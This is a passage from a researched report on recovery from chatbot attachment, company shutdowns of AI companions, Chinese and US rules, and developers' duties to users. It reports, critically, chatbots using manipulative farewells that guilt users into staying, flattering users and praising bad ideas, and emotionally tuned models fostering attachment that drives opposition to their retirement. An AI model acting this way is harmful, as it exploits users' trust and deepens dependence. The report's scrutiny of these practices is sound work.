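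Even if Wellspring helped, it is unclear which part of the treatment helped. The researchers proposed comparing its therapy with two quiet weeks in the woods. They also wanted to compare support groups, classes and different kinds of therapy, and to follow people who had no treatment. A fairly simple trial could use a waiting list. Urgent cases would be treated at once, while half of the other applicants, chosen at random, would start immediately and the rest a few months later.

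It is unclear whether anyone has run such a trial since. Besides the 1992 study, a list of Martin's papers published by the International Cultic Studies Association (ICSA, 2013) includes another on treatment outcomes at Wellspring, which also covers childhood abuse. The Italian researchers did not mention a controlled trial in their 2026 account of what should help former members.

### Therapy and other former members

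Individual therapy can treat problems that a class on manipulation can't, such as nightmares or an older depression. Martin and colleagues describe an early study by Spero in which 65 former members began psychodynamic therapy, which explores how past experiences and unconscious conflicts affect a person now. The 51 who completed it did better afterwards on several tests, including an IQ test. This is encouraging, but people often do better the second time they take a test, and 14 people dropped out.

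Hadding and colleagues interviewed former members in Sweden, some of whom had received trauma-focused therapy and called it life-changing. One credited eye movement therapy with saving their life. In this therapy, a patient recalls a traumatic memory while following a moving object with their eyes. Antidepressants and anti-anxiety drugs had helped only partly. Others still had nightmares, anxiety or alcohol problems despite getting help.

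The participants also said that health services ignored their religious and existential questions. A patient who fears every night that God will punish them for leaving needs to be able to talk about it, even though a doctor may reasonably feel unqualified to discuss it. Treating only the patient's insomnia will probably not be enough.

Some participants found contact with other former members as important as therapy. Among former members, they didn't have to explain why a harmless remark about the group could terrify them. Peer groups are also free and can continue for years. However, an angry newcomer may mostly meet people who are still angry.

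These are a few people's accounts of what helped, so they can't show whether trauma therapy works better than peer support. They do suggest that former members may want both.

### How much do psychologists know?

A former member who looks for a therapist may find one who knows little about these groups. The Italian researchers surveyed 232 people with psychology degrees, 177 of them registered psychologists, between November 2024 and April 2025. Half said they knew little or nothing about group psychological abuse, and 4% said they knew a lot. They most often learned about it from the internet. Few had taken a training course on it, but those who did rated the courses highly.

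Of the 178 people who answered a question about assessment tools, 153 knew of none suitable for these cases. Only three named the Group Psychological Abuse Scale, which the Swedish and American surveys of former members used.

About 43% of respondents had come across at least one case at work. The paper also reports that 47% had personally handled one. That can't be a share of all respondents, so it probably means 47% of those who had come across a case, or about 47 people. This would fit with only 38 people answering the next question, about diagnoses. Depression was the most common diagnosis, followed by anxiety disorders. Seven people mentioned dependent personality disorder.

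The Wellspring results are a reason to be careful with that last diagnosis. The share of clients with very high dependence scores halved within about six months, whereas a personality disorder normally lasts for years. A psychologist who meets someone soon after they leave may mistake temporary dependence for a personality disorder.

The respondents were also divided about treating members who haven't asked for help. About 46% found this acceptable or highly acceptable, while 36% found it unacceptable or only slightly acceptable. The question did not mention force, but the disagreement resembles the old argument over deprogramming.

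Psychologists already interested in the subject were probably more likely to take part, so Italian psychologists in general may know even less. Of the respondents, 98% thought training was important. Former members may not need to wait for therapists with this training, since a good trauma therapist who is willing to ask about the group could still help a great deal.

### Quitting, hobbies and human company

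For chatbot users, much of the evidence on recovery comes from people describing what they tried. In their study of chatbot addiction, Shen and colleagues found 79 Reddit entries that rated an attempt to recover. The most common approach, in 28 entries, was to cut down or stop, often by deleting the app or account. It helped in 13 cases and did not help in 15.

Substitutes seemed to work better for people who used chatbots for role-play. Hobbies or similar creative activities helped in 18 of 19 entries. Some people wrote stories, drew, played games or role-played with other humans. One person suggested choosing hobbies to match the characters, so someone whose characters were chefs might take up cooking. This makes sense if people miss the story, because a novel or a game can supply another one.

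Making human connections came up in only seven entries. All four people with a companion chatbot found connecting with others helpful, but none of the three role-players did. One companion chatbot user deleted the app for good, contacted old friends and made new ones.

These numbers are tiny. If four of the seven would have found company helpful whatever kind of chatbot use they had, those four would all be companion users by chance about once in 35 times. But the researchers compared several strategies across three types of addiction, so one such pattern could easily appear by accident. One more post from a lonely companion user whose attempts to make friends had failed would also have broken the pattern.

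The pattern is still plausible, because friends can replace some of the affection a chatbot companion provides but may do little for someone who misses an elaborate fantasy world. Role-players still have reason to seek friends, since friendship has benefits beyond reducing chatbot use. People with chatbot companions may need help making friends, as many turned to a chatbot because they were lonely.

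*Understanding Risk and Dependency in AI Chatbot Use from User Discourse*, which analysed posts from two other Reddit forums, found similar strategies, including rebuilding routines, seeing people and deliberately staying away from AI. Users often described recovery as regaining control, and seldom as reassurance alone. Many resisted being seen as irrational, even when describing serious distress. A therapist who lets the user set the goals may therefore help more than one who takes the user's phone away.

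### Recovery forums

Users have also set up their own groups. Aspen Deguzman, an 18-year-old from California who had lain awake talking to chatbots on Character.AI, started a forum for people trying to quit it. The forum had more than 800 members by mid-2025, according to 404 Media's *Inside ‘AI Addiction’ Support Groups*. Members borrow much of their language from drug and alcohol recovery. They write about relapses and count how long they have been "clean", which for one member was about two hours. Internet and Technology Addicts Anonymous, an existing support group, also welcomes people who feel addicted to AI.

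Several people told 404 Media that they turned to these groups because therapists had not taken them seriously or because they didn't know where else to go. David, a 40-year-old web developer, said his therapist brushed him off. He started a forum and began learning Japanese to stay away from chatbots. Nathan, who was in high school when he deleted Character.AI in 2023, had no such group. Other users criticised people who posted about leaving, so he wondered whether he was misunderstanding his own problem. He later went back to the app for a few months before deleting it again.

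A forum can reassure someone like Nathan that others have the same difficulty. Jodi Halpern, a bioethicist at the University of California, Berkeley, says that identifying with people who have had related losses can help someone feel empathy for themselves. But a forum full of stories about relapse might make quitting look harder than it is for most people. Deguzman, who runs the recovery forum, was still trying to wean themselves off chatbots.

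The Human Line Project, the support group that Allan Brooks helped found, deals mainly with delusions and other crises. It had about 200 members, including relatives, according to NPR's *AI chatbots upended their lives* (2026). At first, members spent much of their time studying their chatbot transcripts and learning how language models work. They now focus on supporting one another through text channels and weekly audio calls. The moderators say the group does not replace professional therapy, and Brooks also has a therapist.

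James, the member who had tried to rescue ChatGPT, values that people in the support group disagree with him and don't answer instantly. This is a sensible reason to prefer human support after months with a chatbot that agreed with everything. It also suggests that a support group should not be too agreeable.

Some group members still speak with reverence about their chatbot, which upsets people whose partners or parents are deep in a delusion. Dex, a moderator whose marriage ended after his wife began communicating with spirits through ChatGPT, told NPR that he had to ask himself whether he had failed to make her feel heard. Separate rooms for users and relatives might spare people some of this distress, but both say they learn from each other.

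Relatives may need help before the user wants any. Harrison Dupré describes a mother who sat at the top of the stairs while her son cried and screamed in the basement. Dex was messaging her while she texted suicide hotlines. A peer like Dex can keep a relative company on a night like that, but her son also needed urgent professional care.

### Relationship coaching

Amelia Miller calls herself a "Human-AI Relationship Coach". The Taipei Times (2026) columnist who met her assumed that she helped people strengthen their bonds with chatbots, but her aim is closer to the opposite. She started after interviewing a woman whose relationship with ChatGPT had lasted over a year and a half. Berkman Klein Center's *AAI researcher's second job* (2026) describes three parts to her coaching:

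- "artificial intimacy literacy", or learning how chatbots create a sense of closeness
- a personal "AI constitution", in which clients set rules for their own use
- an "analog gym", where they practise being comfortable in conversations with people.

A client might decide, for example, to ask a friend for advice about a quarrel before asking ChatGPT. This suits people who want to keep using AI but rely on it less. The practice conversations may also help people who find human company awkward after months of easy conversation with a chatbot. Simply telling them to see their friends would not help with that awkwardness.

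Miller's background is in research on artificial intimacy and in technology investment, according to Berkman Klein Center's *Amelia Miller*. She had more than a dozen clients, mostly men who work in technology, according to The Hustle's *A coach for your AI relationship woes*. She said demand was higher than she could handle. Demand doesn't show that coaching works, and tech workers who can pay for it may have little in common with a lonely 16-year-old. Coaching also seems a poor choice for someone who is suicidal or losing touch with reality.

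Companies have begun to show interest too. The companion app EVA AI has recruited an "AI Companionship Therapist", according to TechRadar's *When AI dating goes wrong*.

### Addiction, bereavement or manipulation?

Helpers can treat a user's distress as addiction, bereavement or the result of manipulation. Addiction explains why people return to an app they want to leave. Bereavement explains why someone cries over a companion they knew was software. Manipulation explains why a user might feel deceived. It also explains why one man, whose friend believed ChatGPT had helped him find a flaw in physics, told 404 Media that talking to the friend felt like talking to "a cult member".

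The table lists what each approach would probably recommend. These recommendations are inferences from how people treat similar problems, because there is too little evidence on chatbot users to show which advice works.

| | Addiction | Bereavement | Manipulation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main problem | The user can't control their use | The user has lost someone important to them | The chatbot or company exploited the user's trust |
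| Aim | Stop or limit use | Live with the loss | Understand the influence and trust one's own judgement again |
| Using chatbots | Avoid them or set strict limits | No general need to stop | Keep away from the product, at least for a while |
| Saved conversations | Delete them if they trigger a relapse | Keep them as mementos | Reread them as evidence, preferably with someone else |
| Learning how the product worked | Helps to identify triggers | May sound like a dismissal of the grief | Central to recovery |

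**Abstinence.** Someone who keeps deleting and reinstalling Character.AI may find a complete ban easier than moderation. But a ban on all AI is hard to keep if a person's job involves it. David uses chatbots for coding, and his stories and confessions often began on the same services, so he might need to separate work from other uses, for example by using a different account at fixed hours. A person grieving for an AI companion may have no trouble controlling their use, and giving up all AI could deprive them of a useful tool without easing the grief.

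Counting "clean" days can make one lapse feel like a disaster. If someone reads an old conversation on the anniversary of a chatbot companion's disappearance, an addiction counsellor may see a relapse, while a grief counsellor may see ordinary remembrance. What the person does next is probably a better guide to how they are coping than the reading itself. Spending the night trying to bring the companion back is more worrying than closing the file and going to bed.

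**Mementos.** The three approaches differ most on chat logs, because the same file can be a trigger, a keepsake or evidence. Members of the Human Line Project learned from studying their transcripts. But the user who repeatedly brought back a companion from archives of letters and memories prolonged the pain by doing so.

It usually makes sense to wait at least a few days before deciding whether to delete the conversations. Users can save them somewhere inconvenient or leave them with a friend, then delete them later if they still want to. It also helps to export anything they might want before deleting an account. Someone who feels compelled to return whenever they see the file may still be better off without it.

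A person who believed ChatGPT's claims about a mathematical discovery needs to know that a chatbot can produce confident nonsense and praise a bad idea. Knowing this may help them stop blaming themselves and check the next exciting claim elsewhere. It may do little for a widower who already knows that his companion was software. Telling him that it only predicted words could imply that he has nothing to grieve.

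Explanations also need to be accurate. Not everything harmful a chatbot writes is a deliberate tactic, so telling every user that a company manipulated them could replace one false story with another. It might also lead them to reject comfort or insight that was worth keeping.

What helps first depends on what the person can't currently do. Someone who can't stop using the app probably needs limits and substitutes first. Someone who has stopped but can't bear the loss needs a listener who takes the grief seriously, and someone who no longer trusts their own judgement may benefit from going through the chatbot conversations with another person. Anyone with signs of psychosis or suicidal thoughts needs professional help before any of this.

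What helps a person can also change. The married man who deleted his role-play app had succeeded by the standards of addiction treatment, but he was grieving alone. A helper who only counted his days without the app would have seen each one as progress.

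## What have companies and regulators done when chatbot relationships end?

Companies control much of what might make an ending easier or harder, including how much warning people get, whether they can save their conversations and whether a companion can move to another app. Regulators can set terms for these decisions or push a company into making them. The main cases since 2025 differ widely.

| Case | Warning | Pace | What users kept or got instead |
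|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o in ChatGPT, August 2025 | None that the model would go | Overnight | Their chats; GPT-4o again within days, if they paid |
| Character.AI's open-ended chat for under-18s, November 2025 | About four weeks | A shrinking daily limit, then a ban | Features for making stories and videos |
| GPT-4o in ChatGPT, February 2026 | 15 days | All at once | Their chats; newer models with adjustable warmth |
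| Doubao's characters, July 2026 | 12 days | All at once | Three months to save chats; another app |
| Qwen's characters, July 2026 | 12 days at most | All at once | Whatever they had already saved |
| Character.AI's bankruptcy, October 2026 | No closing date | Still running in early December | Data export; a link to support resources |

### What China's rules require

Five Chinese government bodies issued the country's first national rules on human-like chatbots on 10 April 2026, and the rules took effect on 15 July. They apply to services that offer continuing emotional interaction by imitating a person's character, thinking and way of communicating. Work assistants and homework tools are exempt unless they do this.

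Sixth Tone's *China's Chatbot Users Are Grieving the Loss of Their AI Partners* (2026) describes China's rules as banning services that "induce emotional dependence or harm real-life relationships". The full text, which the Japanese law firm City-Yuwa translated in *人工知能擬人化インタラクティブサービス管理暫定弁法* (2026), is narrower. Companies may not flatter users so much that they become dependent and their real relationships suffer, and may not make dependence a goal of the service. Adults can still have a chatbot companion, and the rules encourage companionship services for elderly people. Minors may not have virtual partners or relatives.

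Four articles bear on endings:

- Article 10 makes companies responsible for safety at every stage of a service, including upgrades and termination.
- Article 16 lets users copy and delete their chat records.
- Article 19 requires an easy way out. When a user asks to leave, the company must stop the service promptly and may not obstruct them by carrying on the interaction.
- Article 20 requires companies to tell users in advance that a service will stop or, if that is impossible, to publish an announcement promptly.

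Article 19 would apparently forbid most of the manipulative farewells that De Freitas and colleagues tested, including hints that the chatbot has more to say. It is less clear whether the article covers an emotional message shown to someone deleting an account.

Article 20 is much weaker. It sets no minimum notice period and does not mention support or moving a companion elsewhere, so a company that warned its users the day before would seem to comply. The penalties are also small for a large company. Unless another law sets a different penalty, a company that refuses to correct a violation can be fined up to 100,000 yuan, or up to 200,000 yuan (less than $30,000) if someone's life or health has suffered. Regulators can also order a company to stop the service, but that would end more relationships.

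### Why Doubao and Qwen closed their characters

ByteDance's Doubao and Alibaba's Qwen are general assistants with hundreds of millions of users. Both let people create their own characters, which the companies call agents. In early July, both companies announced that they would shut down these agents on 15 July, the day the rules took effect. National Business Daily's *突发！豆包、千问：将下线智能体功能* (2026) also reports a Qwen message saying that human-like and user-made characters would close on 10 July, so some Qwen users may have had only a week's notice.

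Qwen and Doubao shut down their characters on the same day. Doubao's users could still read and save their old chats until 15 October, while Qwen's users lost access to anything they hadn't saved. Sixth Tone contrasts Qwen's immediate shutdown with a three-month grace period at Doubao, which makes Doubao sound more generous than it was, because its users couldn't keep talking to their companions during those months. The extra time does help someone who is too upset in July to decide whether to save their chats.

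Copying chat records was also laborious, which makes a right to copy them less useful. Doubao suggested taking screenshots or exporting text, but it had no button for exporting everything. Huxiu's *字节阿里旗下豆包千问下架智能体 用户虚拟伴侣面临断连* (2026), a report by the Economic Observer, a Chinese business newspaper, describes a user who had talked to a character for over a year. To copy her chats, she would have had to scroll through tens of thousands of messages and tick them one by one.

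ByteDance directed users to Maoxiang, its separate app for character chat. Doubao's notice mentioned only creating new characters there. Huxiu reports that users could move some data, but not the chatbot's memory of past conversations. A transferred companion might keep its name and description without that memory, much like the changed companions that some people mourned after an update.

The rules did not require these closures. Doubao's notice gave a "product adjustment" as the reason, but a ByteDance employee told the Economic Observer that the rules were the direct cause, because complying would be demanding and risky. Users had made a vast number of characters, and some had started romances even with language-practice partners. Closing everything, including tools the rules exempt, was the easiest way to avoid trouble.

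Uncertainty about the rules probably contributed to the shutdowns too. In early July, Lü (2026) reported in *豆包、千问同步下线智能体功能，网友不满平台动作“一刀切”* that the authorities had not yet published detailed standards. An industry observer quoted by Ma and Zhang (2026) in *Chinese LLMs Doubao, Qwen to shut down personalized AI agents* suggested that the companies also wanted to invest less in services that earned little.

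By contrast, MiniMax, which runs the companion app Xingye, said it had drawn up a plan to comply with the rules and expected no major changes to its business. The companies most willing to drop their users' companions were therefore those for which companionship was a sideline. Users attached to ChatGPT or other general assistants may face the same risk.

### How Chinese users responded

Li, a 24-year-old postgraduate, had talked to a character called Scaramouche on Doubao for about two years, at one point for more than five hours a day. "The platform's decision effectively ended our relationship," she told Sixth Tone. She said she understood the business and regulatory pressures behind the shutdown, but not why it was so blunt.

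Another user, Chen, had modelled a character on her ex-boyfriend and exchanged more than 35,000 messages with it. She described this as an addiction that kept her clinging to the past. Yet she responded to losing the character by joining a group campaigning for users' rights, moving her data to Maoxiang and paying to create another version on a third service. None of the replacements felt the same, and she would gladly pay to have the original back. Her story fits the repair attempts that Poonsiriwong and colleagues describe, and it suggests that closing a product does not necessarily end a compulsive attachment.

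Zoe, a user interviewed for TMTPost's *千万人与豆包AI伴侣共度的最后一周，哪些小厂在“商战”中喝汤？* (2026), managed to export her chats but didn't know what to do with them. She compared starting again on a new app to raising a stranger from scratch. Angry users gave Maoxiang one-star reviews, and some repeated a rumour that ByteDance had closed the characters to drive people to Maoxiang. TMTPost could not trace the rumour to a source. Some of Maoxiang's existing users resented the reviews, and one pointed out that the app was free and that getting to know any new character takes time.

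Xingye and other competing apps advertised tools for moving a companion with one click and promised that users would never lose contact. That promise may comfort people, but no company can be sure of keeping it. One person who moved to Xingye no longer trusted large companies and preferred a smaller one that at least wanted its users.

According to Lü, some wanted to pay to keep their characters, while others thought identity checks could protect minors without a shutdown for everyone. But identity checks would not have helped every young user. Huxiu describes Ruirui, a student about to start her last year of high school, whose classmates had insulted her over a problem with her legs. She talked to a character for more than 200 days and had given it one basic instruction, never to look down on her. If she was under 18 and regulators considered the character a virtual partner, she would have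 lost it under the rules even if Doubao had stayed open.

Journalists chose these people because they had something to say about the closures. Ma and Zhang found mixed reactions on Weibo, a Chinese social media site, where some users saw the closure as a sensible business decision.

### Character.AI and its teenage users

Character.AI's restriction on minors was the most gradual of these endings. On 29 October 2025, the company announced that people under 18 would lose open-ended chat by 25 November. Until then, it limited their open-ended chat to two hours a day and said it would lower the limit over the following weeks. It apologised to its teenage users and offered them other features, such as making videos and stories with characters.

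Character.AI combined a gradual reduction with a fixed end date, which gave users little reason to hope for a reprieve but might also have turned the last weeks into a countdown. The company does not seem to have published anything on how its teenage users coped.

### Character.AI's bankruptcy and sale

Character.AI filed for bankruptcy on 12 October 2026, when it was losing $8 million to $9 million a month. In *An Update on Character.ai* (2026), the company said it hoped to sell the platform as a going concern but would wind it down if it found no suitable buyer. It reminded users that they could export their data or delete their accounts, and linked to a page of support resources.

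By including that link in a bankruptcy announcement, the company acknowledged that some users would be upset. It said it intended to warn subscribers before any change that affected paid features, but made no similar statement to users of the free version. Both groups then waited about seven weeks to learn whether their companions were likely to remain available.

On 2 December, *Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction* (2026) named Smirks and Pangs Acquisition LLC as the winning bidder. Its bid was worth more than $32 million, including $24.7 million in cash. Disney separately bid $20 million, mainly for a licence to some of the technology, excluding the app and users' chats. Smirks and Pangs plans to keep the platform running, and adult users' accounts, characters and chat histories will move with it.

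For an attached adult, a sale may be the best outcome in these cases because it would keep the companion and its history together. But the buyer would own the models and could change them, as Replika and OpenAI changed theirs.

The sale raises a privacy problem that a closure might not. Smirks and Pangs was formed on 13 November, one day before Character.AI chose it to make the opening bid for the app. Character.AI tried to keep the bidder's backer secret until the judge required disclosure, according to Harrison Dupré (2026) in *Bankrupt Chatbot Startup Looking to Sell Troves of Child Data*. The backer was Octave Advisors, a New York investment firm. People who had confided in a character now had to decide whether to trust an owner they had never heard of.

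The attorneys general of 42 states objected to Character.AI's bankruptcy sale. They say the data includes chats from more than 21 million American accounts, 2.1 million of them belonging to minors. According to The News International's *Character.ai sells app and ongoing business* (2026), they want the buyer to keep the company's original privacy commitments, and they want limits on transferring or reselling sensitive conversations. US bankruptcy law restricts sales of personal data that would break the seller's privacy policy, but a court can approve one after an independent ombudsman reviews it.

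Character.AI replies that it is not selling data to a data buyer, and that no accounts or data of under-18s will go to Smirks and Pangs. This answers part of the objection, but only if the company knows which users are minors. If a 15-year-old registered as an adult and the age checks missed it, their chats could be transferred with the rest. The company also did not say in its announcement whether it would delete the minors' data. Teenagers who want to keep old chats would be wise to export them before the sale closes, which the company expects around 31 December.

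The sale was not final as of 5 December because the judge had not yet ruled on it. The court first scheduled the hearing for 3 and 4 December, according to *Chapter 11 Update and Transaction Notice* (2026), but then moved it to 7 and 8 December. If the sale falls through, a backup bidder, Immersive Holdings, could buy the platform.

### How OpenAI and Anthropic retire models

OpenAI changed its approach to notice between its two removals of GPT-4o. It first removed the model abruptly in August 2025, then brought it back for paying users only. Sam Altman called the removal a mistake and promised plenty of notice if the company ever withdrew GPT-4o again.

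OpenAI announced the second removal on 29 January 2026 and carried it out on 13 February. Fifteen days' notice is far better than none, but hardly "plenty" for someone who has built a daily routine around a companion. Users kept their conversations and could continue them with newer models, and OpenAI pointed to settings that make those models warmer or more enthusiastic. These settings might satisfy someone who liked GPT-4o's tone, but probably not someone who thought the companion was GPT-4o itself.

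The company justified the decision partly by saying that only 0.1% of users still chose GPT-4o each day. ChatGPT had hundreds of millions of users, so this could have been several hundred thousand people. The figure leaves out anyone who would have chosen GPT-4o but didn't pay for a subscription.

In November 2025, Anthropic promised to preserve the weights of every publicly released model for as long as the company exists. Weights are the numbers that store what a model has learned, so keeping them makes it possible to bring a retired model back. Anthropic also promised to interview each model before retirement and record any preferences it expresses, but did not commit to acting on them. Its reasons included the loss to users who value a particular model, as well as safety, research and the possible welfare of the models.

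Most of this does little for an attached user, who can't talk to stored weights. Two other steps are more useful. In a trial interview, Claude Sonnet 3.6's responses included a request for more support for users attached to particular models, and Anthropic then published guidance for people going through a model change. In early 2026, it also kept Claude Opus 3 available to paying users after retiring it, but it has not promised to do this for every model. Anthropic gives software developers at least 60 days' notice of a retirement, four times as long as ChatGPT users had before GPT-4o's second removal.

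### What US state laws require

California's SB 243, in force since January 2026, was one of the first American laws on companion chatbots. It requires companies to:

- tell users that they are talking to AI, if a reasonable person might otherwise think it was human
- have a published procedure for dealing with suicidal thoughts, including referral to crisis services
- remind users they know to be minors to take a break at least every three hours, and take steps to keep sexually explicit images from them
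- report each year, from July 2027, on how often they referred users to crisis services.

People harmed by a violation of the law can sue for at least $1,000 per violation. The law does not cover how to close a service, change a companion or help users afterwards. Its suicide-prevention procedure applies to operating chatbots. If a user becomes suicidal because a chatbot has closed, the company no longer has a conversation in which it could notice.

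New York's law, in force since November 2025, also requires a procedure for responding to suicidal thoughts and regular reminders that the companion isn't human. A Washington State law comes closer to dealing with endings. From January 2027, companies will have to take reasonable measures to stop companion chatbots from expressing loneliness, guilt or abandonment when a minor tries to end a conversation, cut down or delete an account. Unlike China's Article 19, the law mentions deleting an account, but it protects only minors and doesn't deal with companies that withdraw a companion.

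JCOTS's *AI Chatbots* (2026), a report by a technology commission of Virginia's legislature, counts almost 100 chatbot bills introduced during 2026 and 16 states that had passed one by the end of July. Ten of the new laws have specific provisions for minors. The report lists "weak disengagement mechanisms" among the design features associated with emotional harm, and it recommends treating all chatbots used for companionship alike, even those not sold as companions. That would help people attached to general assistants. But legislators have concentrated on what happens during chatbot relationships, and none of the state laws described here requires a company to give notice before ending one.

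Even where no chatbot law addresses this, users can often get copies of their chats under general privacy law if they ask before the company deletes them. Californians can ask larger companies for a copy of their personal data or ask them to delete it, and people in the European Union have similar rights.

### What is required, voluntary and untested

| Step | Required by these laws? | Voluntary examples |
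|---|---|---|
| Notice before a service closes | In China, with no minimum period | OpenAI's 15 days in 2026 |
| Letting users leave a conversation without obstruction | In China; for minors in Washington from 2027, in part | Flourish's farewells |
| A copy of past chats | In China, and under privacy law in California and the EU | Doubao's three months of access after closing |
| Gradual reduction before the end | No | Character.AI's shrinking limit for minors |
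| Moving a companion to another app | No | Doubao's partial transfer to Maoxiang |
| Support for users who lose a companion | No | Character.AI's resources and Anthropic's guidance |
| Keeping an old model available | No | OpenAI in 2025 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 3 |

Nobody seems to have published an evaluation of whether any of these steps reduces distress after a chatbot relationship ends. Chen Yu, a researcher at Fudan University in Shanghai, told Sixth Tone that platforms should give users ways to mourn, save memories and move their characters. This is sensible, though saved chats can also encourage users to try to restore the companion they lost.

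Doubao and Qwen closed their characters in China on the same day, but only Doubao's users could keep reading their old chats for three months. Researchers could compare the two groups to see whether this access made a difference, though Doubao's users also had an official replacement app and may have been more attached to begin with.

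## What do developers owe users during and after an ending?

Chatbot laws require little of a company that is about to withdraw a companion, so what it owes its users is mostly a moral question. The answer depends on why it would owe them more than any company owes customers when it discontinues a product they love.

### Why a company might be responsible

In *The Sorrows of Young Chatbot Users*, Voinea, Register and colleagues (2026) start from the principle that people are responsible for harm they could reasonably have foreseen and prevented. They treat chatbots as a kind of fiction, in which users play make-believe with a character they usually know isn't real. Their title refers to Goethe's *The Sorrows of Young Werther*, a 1774 novel that people at the time linked to suicides among young men. Unlike Goethe, who could not alter the copies he had sold or see how each reader was reacting,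 a chatbot company can monitor individual conversations and change its product at any time. It can therefore be responsible for harm even if it can't predict exactly what the chatbot will write.

The paper is mainly about harmful conversations, but the argument seems even stronger for endings. A company usually chooses when to switch its chatbot off, whereas it doesn't know what the chatbot will say tomorrow. It can also know that a closure will upset some users without reading anyone's private messages.

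Voinea and colleagues' recommendations include reminders that the chatbot is fictional, safety testing and outside audits. If serious harm continues, they think a company may have to withdraw the product, but they don't discuss how to withdraw something that people love. As an example of a company stepping in quickly, they cite Replika's removal of erotic role-play, which left many users grieving.

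That grief is now easy to foresee. De Freitas, Castelo and colleagues (2024), in *Lessons From an App Update at Replika AI*, searched 12,793 forum posts from around the time of the update for phrases about mental-health problems. The share of posts with such phrases rose from 0.13% (4 posts) before the update to 0.65% (63 posts) after it. These shares are small, but forum moderators were worried enough to post links to suicide prevention hotlines. De Freitas and Cohen (2025), in *Unregulated emotional risks of AI wellness apps*, also list ambiguous loss among the risks that call for safeguards. A company could hardly say now that it had not expected such a reaction, as Replika's owner perhaps could have in February 2023.

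Companies also profit from users' attachment. Chen and Hiniker contrast this with human relationships, in which partners ideally invest in each other freely. Profit alone doesn't create a special duty, but profiting from attachment gives a company a reason to make leaving difficult, so users shouldn't have to rely on its goodwill.

A better reason is that some companies encouraged the dependence. Replika advertised a companion that was "Always here to listen and talk" and sold lifetime subscriptions for $299.99. Subscribers could make the companion their spouse, and the app invited them to "Exchange vows and roleplay married life". A company that sells this can't fairly treat the end of the relationship as routine maintenance. Lai argues that companies that deliberately create companion-like personas take on long-term obligations. This argument applies less clearly to a general assistant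 whose users became attached by accident, although its maker still has some responsibility once it knows about the attachment.

The Bennett School (2025), a public policy school at Cambridge, would hold developers to the standards that apply to people when AI performs human functions. A company offering a therapy chatbot would then have to follow the rules for therapists, who are not supposed to stop treating patients without warning. The comparison is less helpful for romantic chatbots, because a human partner may leave at any time.

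### The case against a duty

Adults choose these products, and many know that software changes. It would be insulting to treat them as too fragile to cope with an update. But users who accept that a service may end can still expect the developer to end it with care, just as a tenant who knows a lease can end still expects notice. Teenagers also can't accept these risks in the way adults can.

Companies need freedom to change or close their products. In *Artificial Companions*, a university course page, Elliott asks whether a company may ethically delete the data behind an artificial friendship, and weighs this against the large sums companies invest. A duty to keep every companion running could force a company to keep running an expensive or unsafe model for decades. Heavy duties can also backfire. Doubao and Qwen, for example, dropped their characters as new rules took effect.

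Preserving companions might also deepen dependence. *Empathy Is Not What Changed* (2026) cites a researcher's warning that a model tuned to people's emotions can lead them to oppose its retirement, which makes the attachment a safety concern. If developers always kept a model when users protested, the models that remained would be the ones people found hardest to give up.

However, many protesters wanted more than the model. For *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles*, Wu (2026) collected 61,846 posts with the #Keep4o hashtag from August 2025 to March 2026. A language model sorted the 57,419 posts that were clear enough to classify and found explicit demands in 27,560 of them. The table shows some of these demands, and a post could make more than one.

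| Demand | Share of posts with a demand |
|---|---|
| OpenAI should explain its decisions, respond to users and take responsibility | 46% |
| Restore or keep GPT-4o | 42% |
| Stop or reverse changes to the model's behaviour | 21% |
| Let users choose their model | 20% |
| Make the transition fair, with notice and adequate replacements | 12% |
| Preserve the model long term or let people run it themselves | 4% |
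| Compensate users or provide other redress | 1% |

These figures are provisional because Wu had not yet tested how reliably the language model classified demands. The posts also came from only 6,270 accounts, all using a campaign's hashtag. And people can demand things that nobody owes them. Still, OpenAI could have met the most common demand without keeping GPT-4o forever.

The objections are strong against a duty to keep companions running but much weaker against a duty to end them decently, which costs far less and still lets the company close.

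### Before an ending

From the day someone signs up, a company should tell them that it may change the companion or close the service, and it should not sell "lifetime" access that it may be unable to provide. Poonsiriwong and colleagues hope this would make users less likely to see a later change as malicious, but the evidence that it would reduce grief is weak. The Bennett School doubts that telling people they are talking to software does much, and telling them that the software is temporary may not do much either. The better argument for disclosure is that people deserve to know what they are paying for.

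Advance notice has stronger support. One creative professional in Lai's study called losing GPT-4o without notice "a huge blow to business", and another user wished for a chance to say goodbye. This shows that people want notice, but not that notice reduces grief. Some of Soulmate's users were distraught despite a few days' warning. Nobody has tested how much notice is enough. Anthropic gives software developers at least 60 days' notice, which would be a reasonable starting point for ordinary users.

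Poonsiriwong and colleagues also suggest that companies assess the likely emotional effects before changing a model, including whether users will understand what has happened. Their suggestion is untested, but a company could start by showing a draft of its announcement to a few attached users.

### During an ending

Users should be able to leave without the chatbot pleading or making them feel guilty. This duty has the best experimental support. In the Jessie experiment, manipulative replies to a goodbye kept people talking, though only briefly. Chen and Hiniker recommend that companions accept a break-up gracefully and that companies stop them from threatening suicide. A customer who has decided to go shouldn't have to argue with the product, even without proof of lasting harm.

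The company should also tell users clearly whether the model, the companion's memory and the saved chats will disappear, and whether any of them might return. People who think a loss is reversible often seem to get stuck trying to reverse it, though the evidence for this is fairly weak.

An experiment by De Freitas and colleagues bears on both clarity and choice. They asked 320 users of companion apps to imagine an update to their app. Some read that their companion had become cold and rejected them, while others read that it had not changed. Some in each group also read that they could return to the companion as it was before the update. The table shows their average scores for how much they would mourn.

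| Imagined update | No way back | Option to go back |
|---|---|---|
| Companion became cold | 51 | 39 |
| Companion did not change | 8 | 16 |

The option to go back reduced mourning after a bad update by almost a quarter, but mourning remained much higher than when nothing had changed. This moderately supports giving users some choice over how quickly they switch, for example by running the old and new models side by side for a while. However, the participants only imagined a loss, and the option they read about was a full return rather than a slower transition.

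The same option increased mourning when the companion had not changed. The researchers suggest it may have made people suspect a hidden difference. If so, even a well-meant offer can unsettle people unless the company explains exactly what has changed.

Users should also be able to export their chats easily, and Poonsiriwong and colleagues recommend open, readable formats. People have spent hours copying conversations by hand, which is good evidence that many want to keep them, but nobody has tested whether keeping them helps. Voinea and colleagues describe users as co-creators of the fiction, so a company that deletes the only copy destroys something the user helped write.

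Developers owe users courtesy, which is easy to give. In November 2025, a member of OpenAI's technical staff wrote of GPT-4o, "I hope it dies soon", according to Wu. He also called the model "insufficiently aligned", which is a legitimate criticism. But people grieving for a chatbot already face mockery, and the company's staff should not add to it.

### After an ending

Companies should offer access to support. The Replika posts are good evidence that some people struggle after a change, but there is no evidence that a link to a helpline makes them feel better. A small company could list crisis lines and peer groups, and a large one could also pay trained staff to answer messages for a few weeks instead of leaving this to volunteer moderators.

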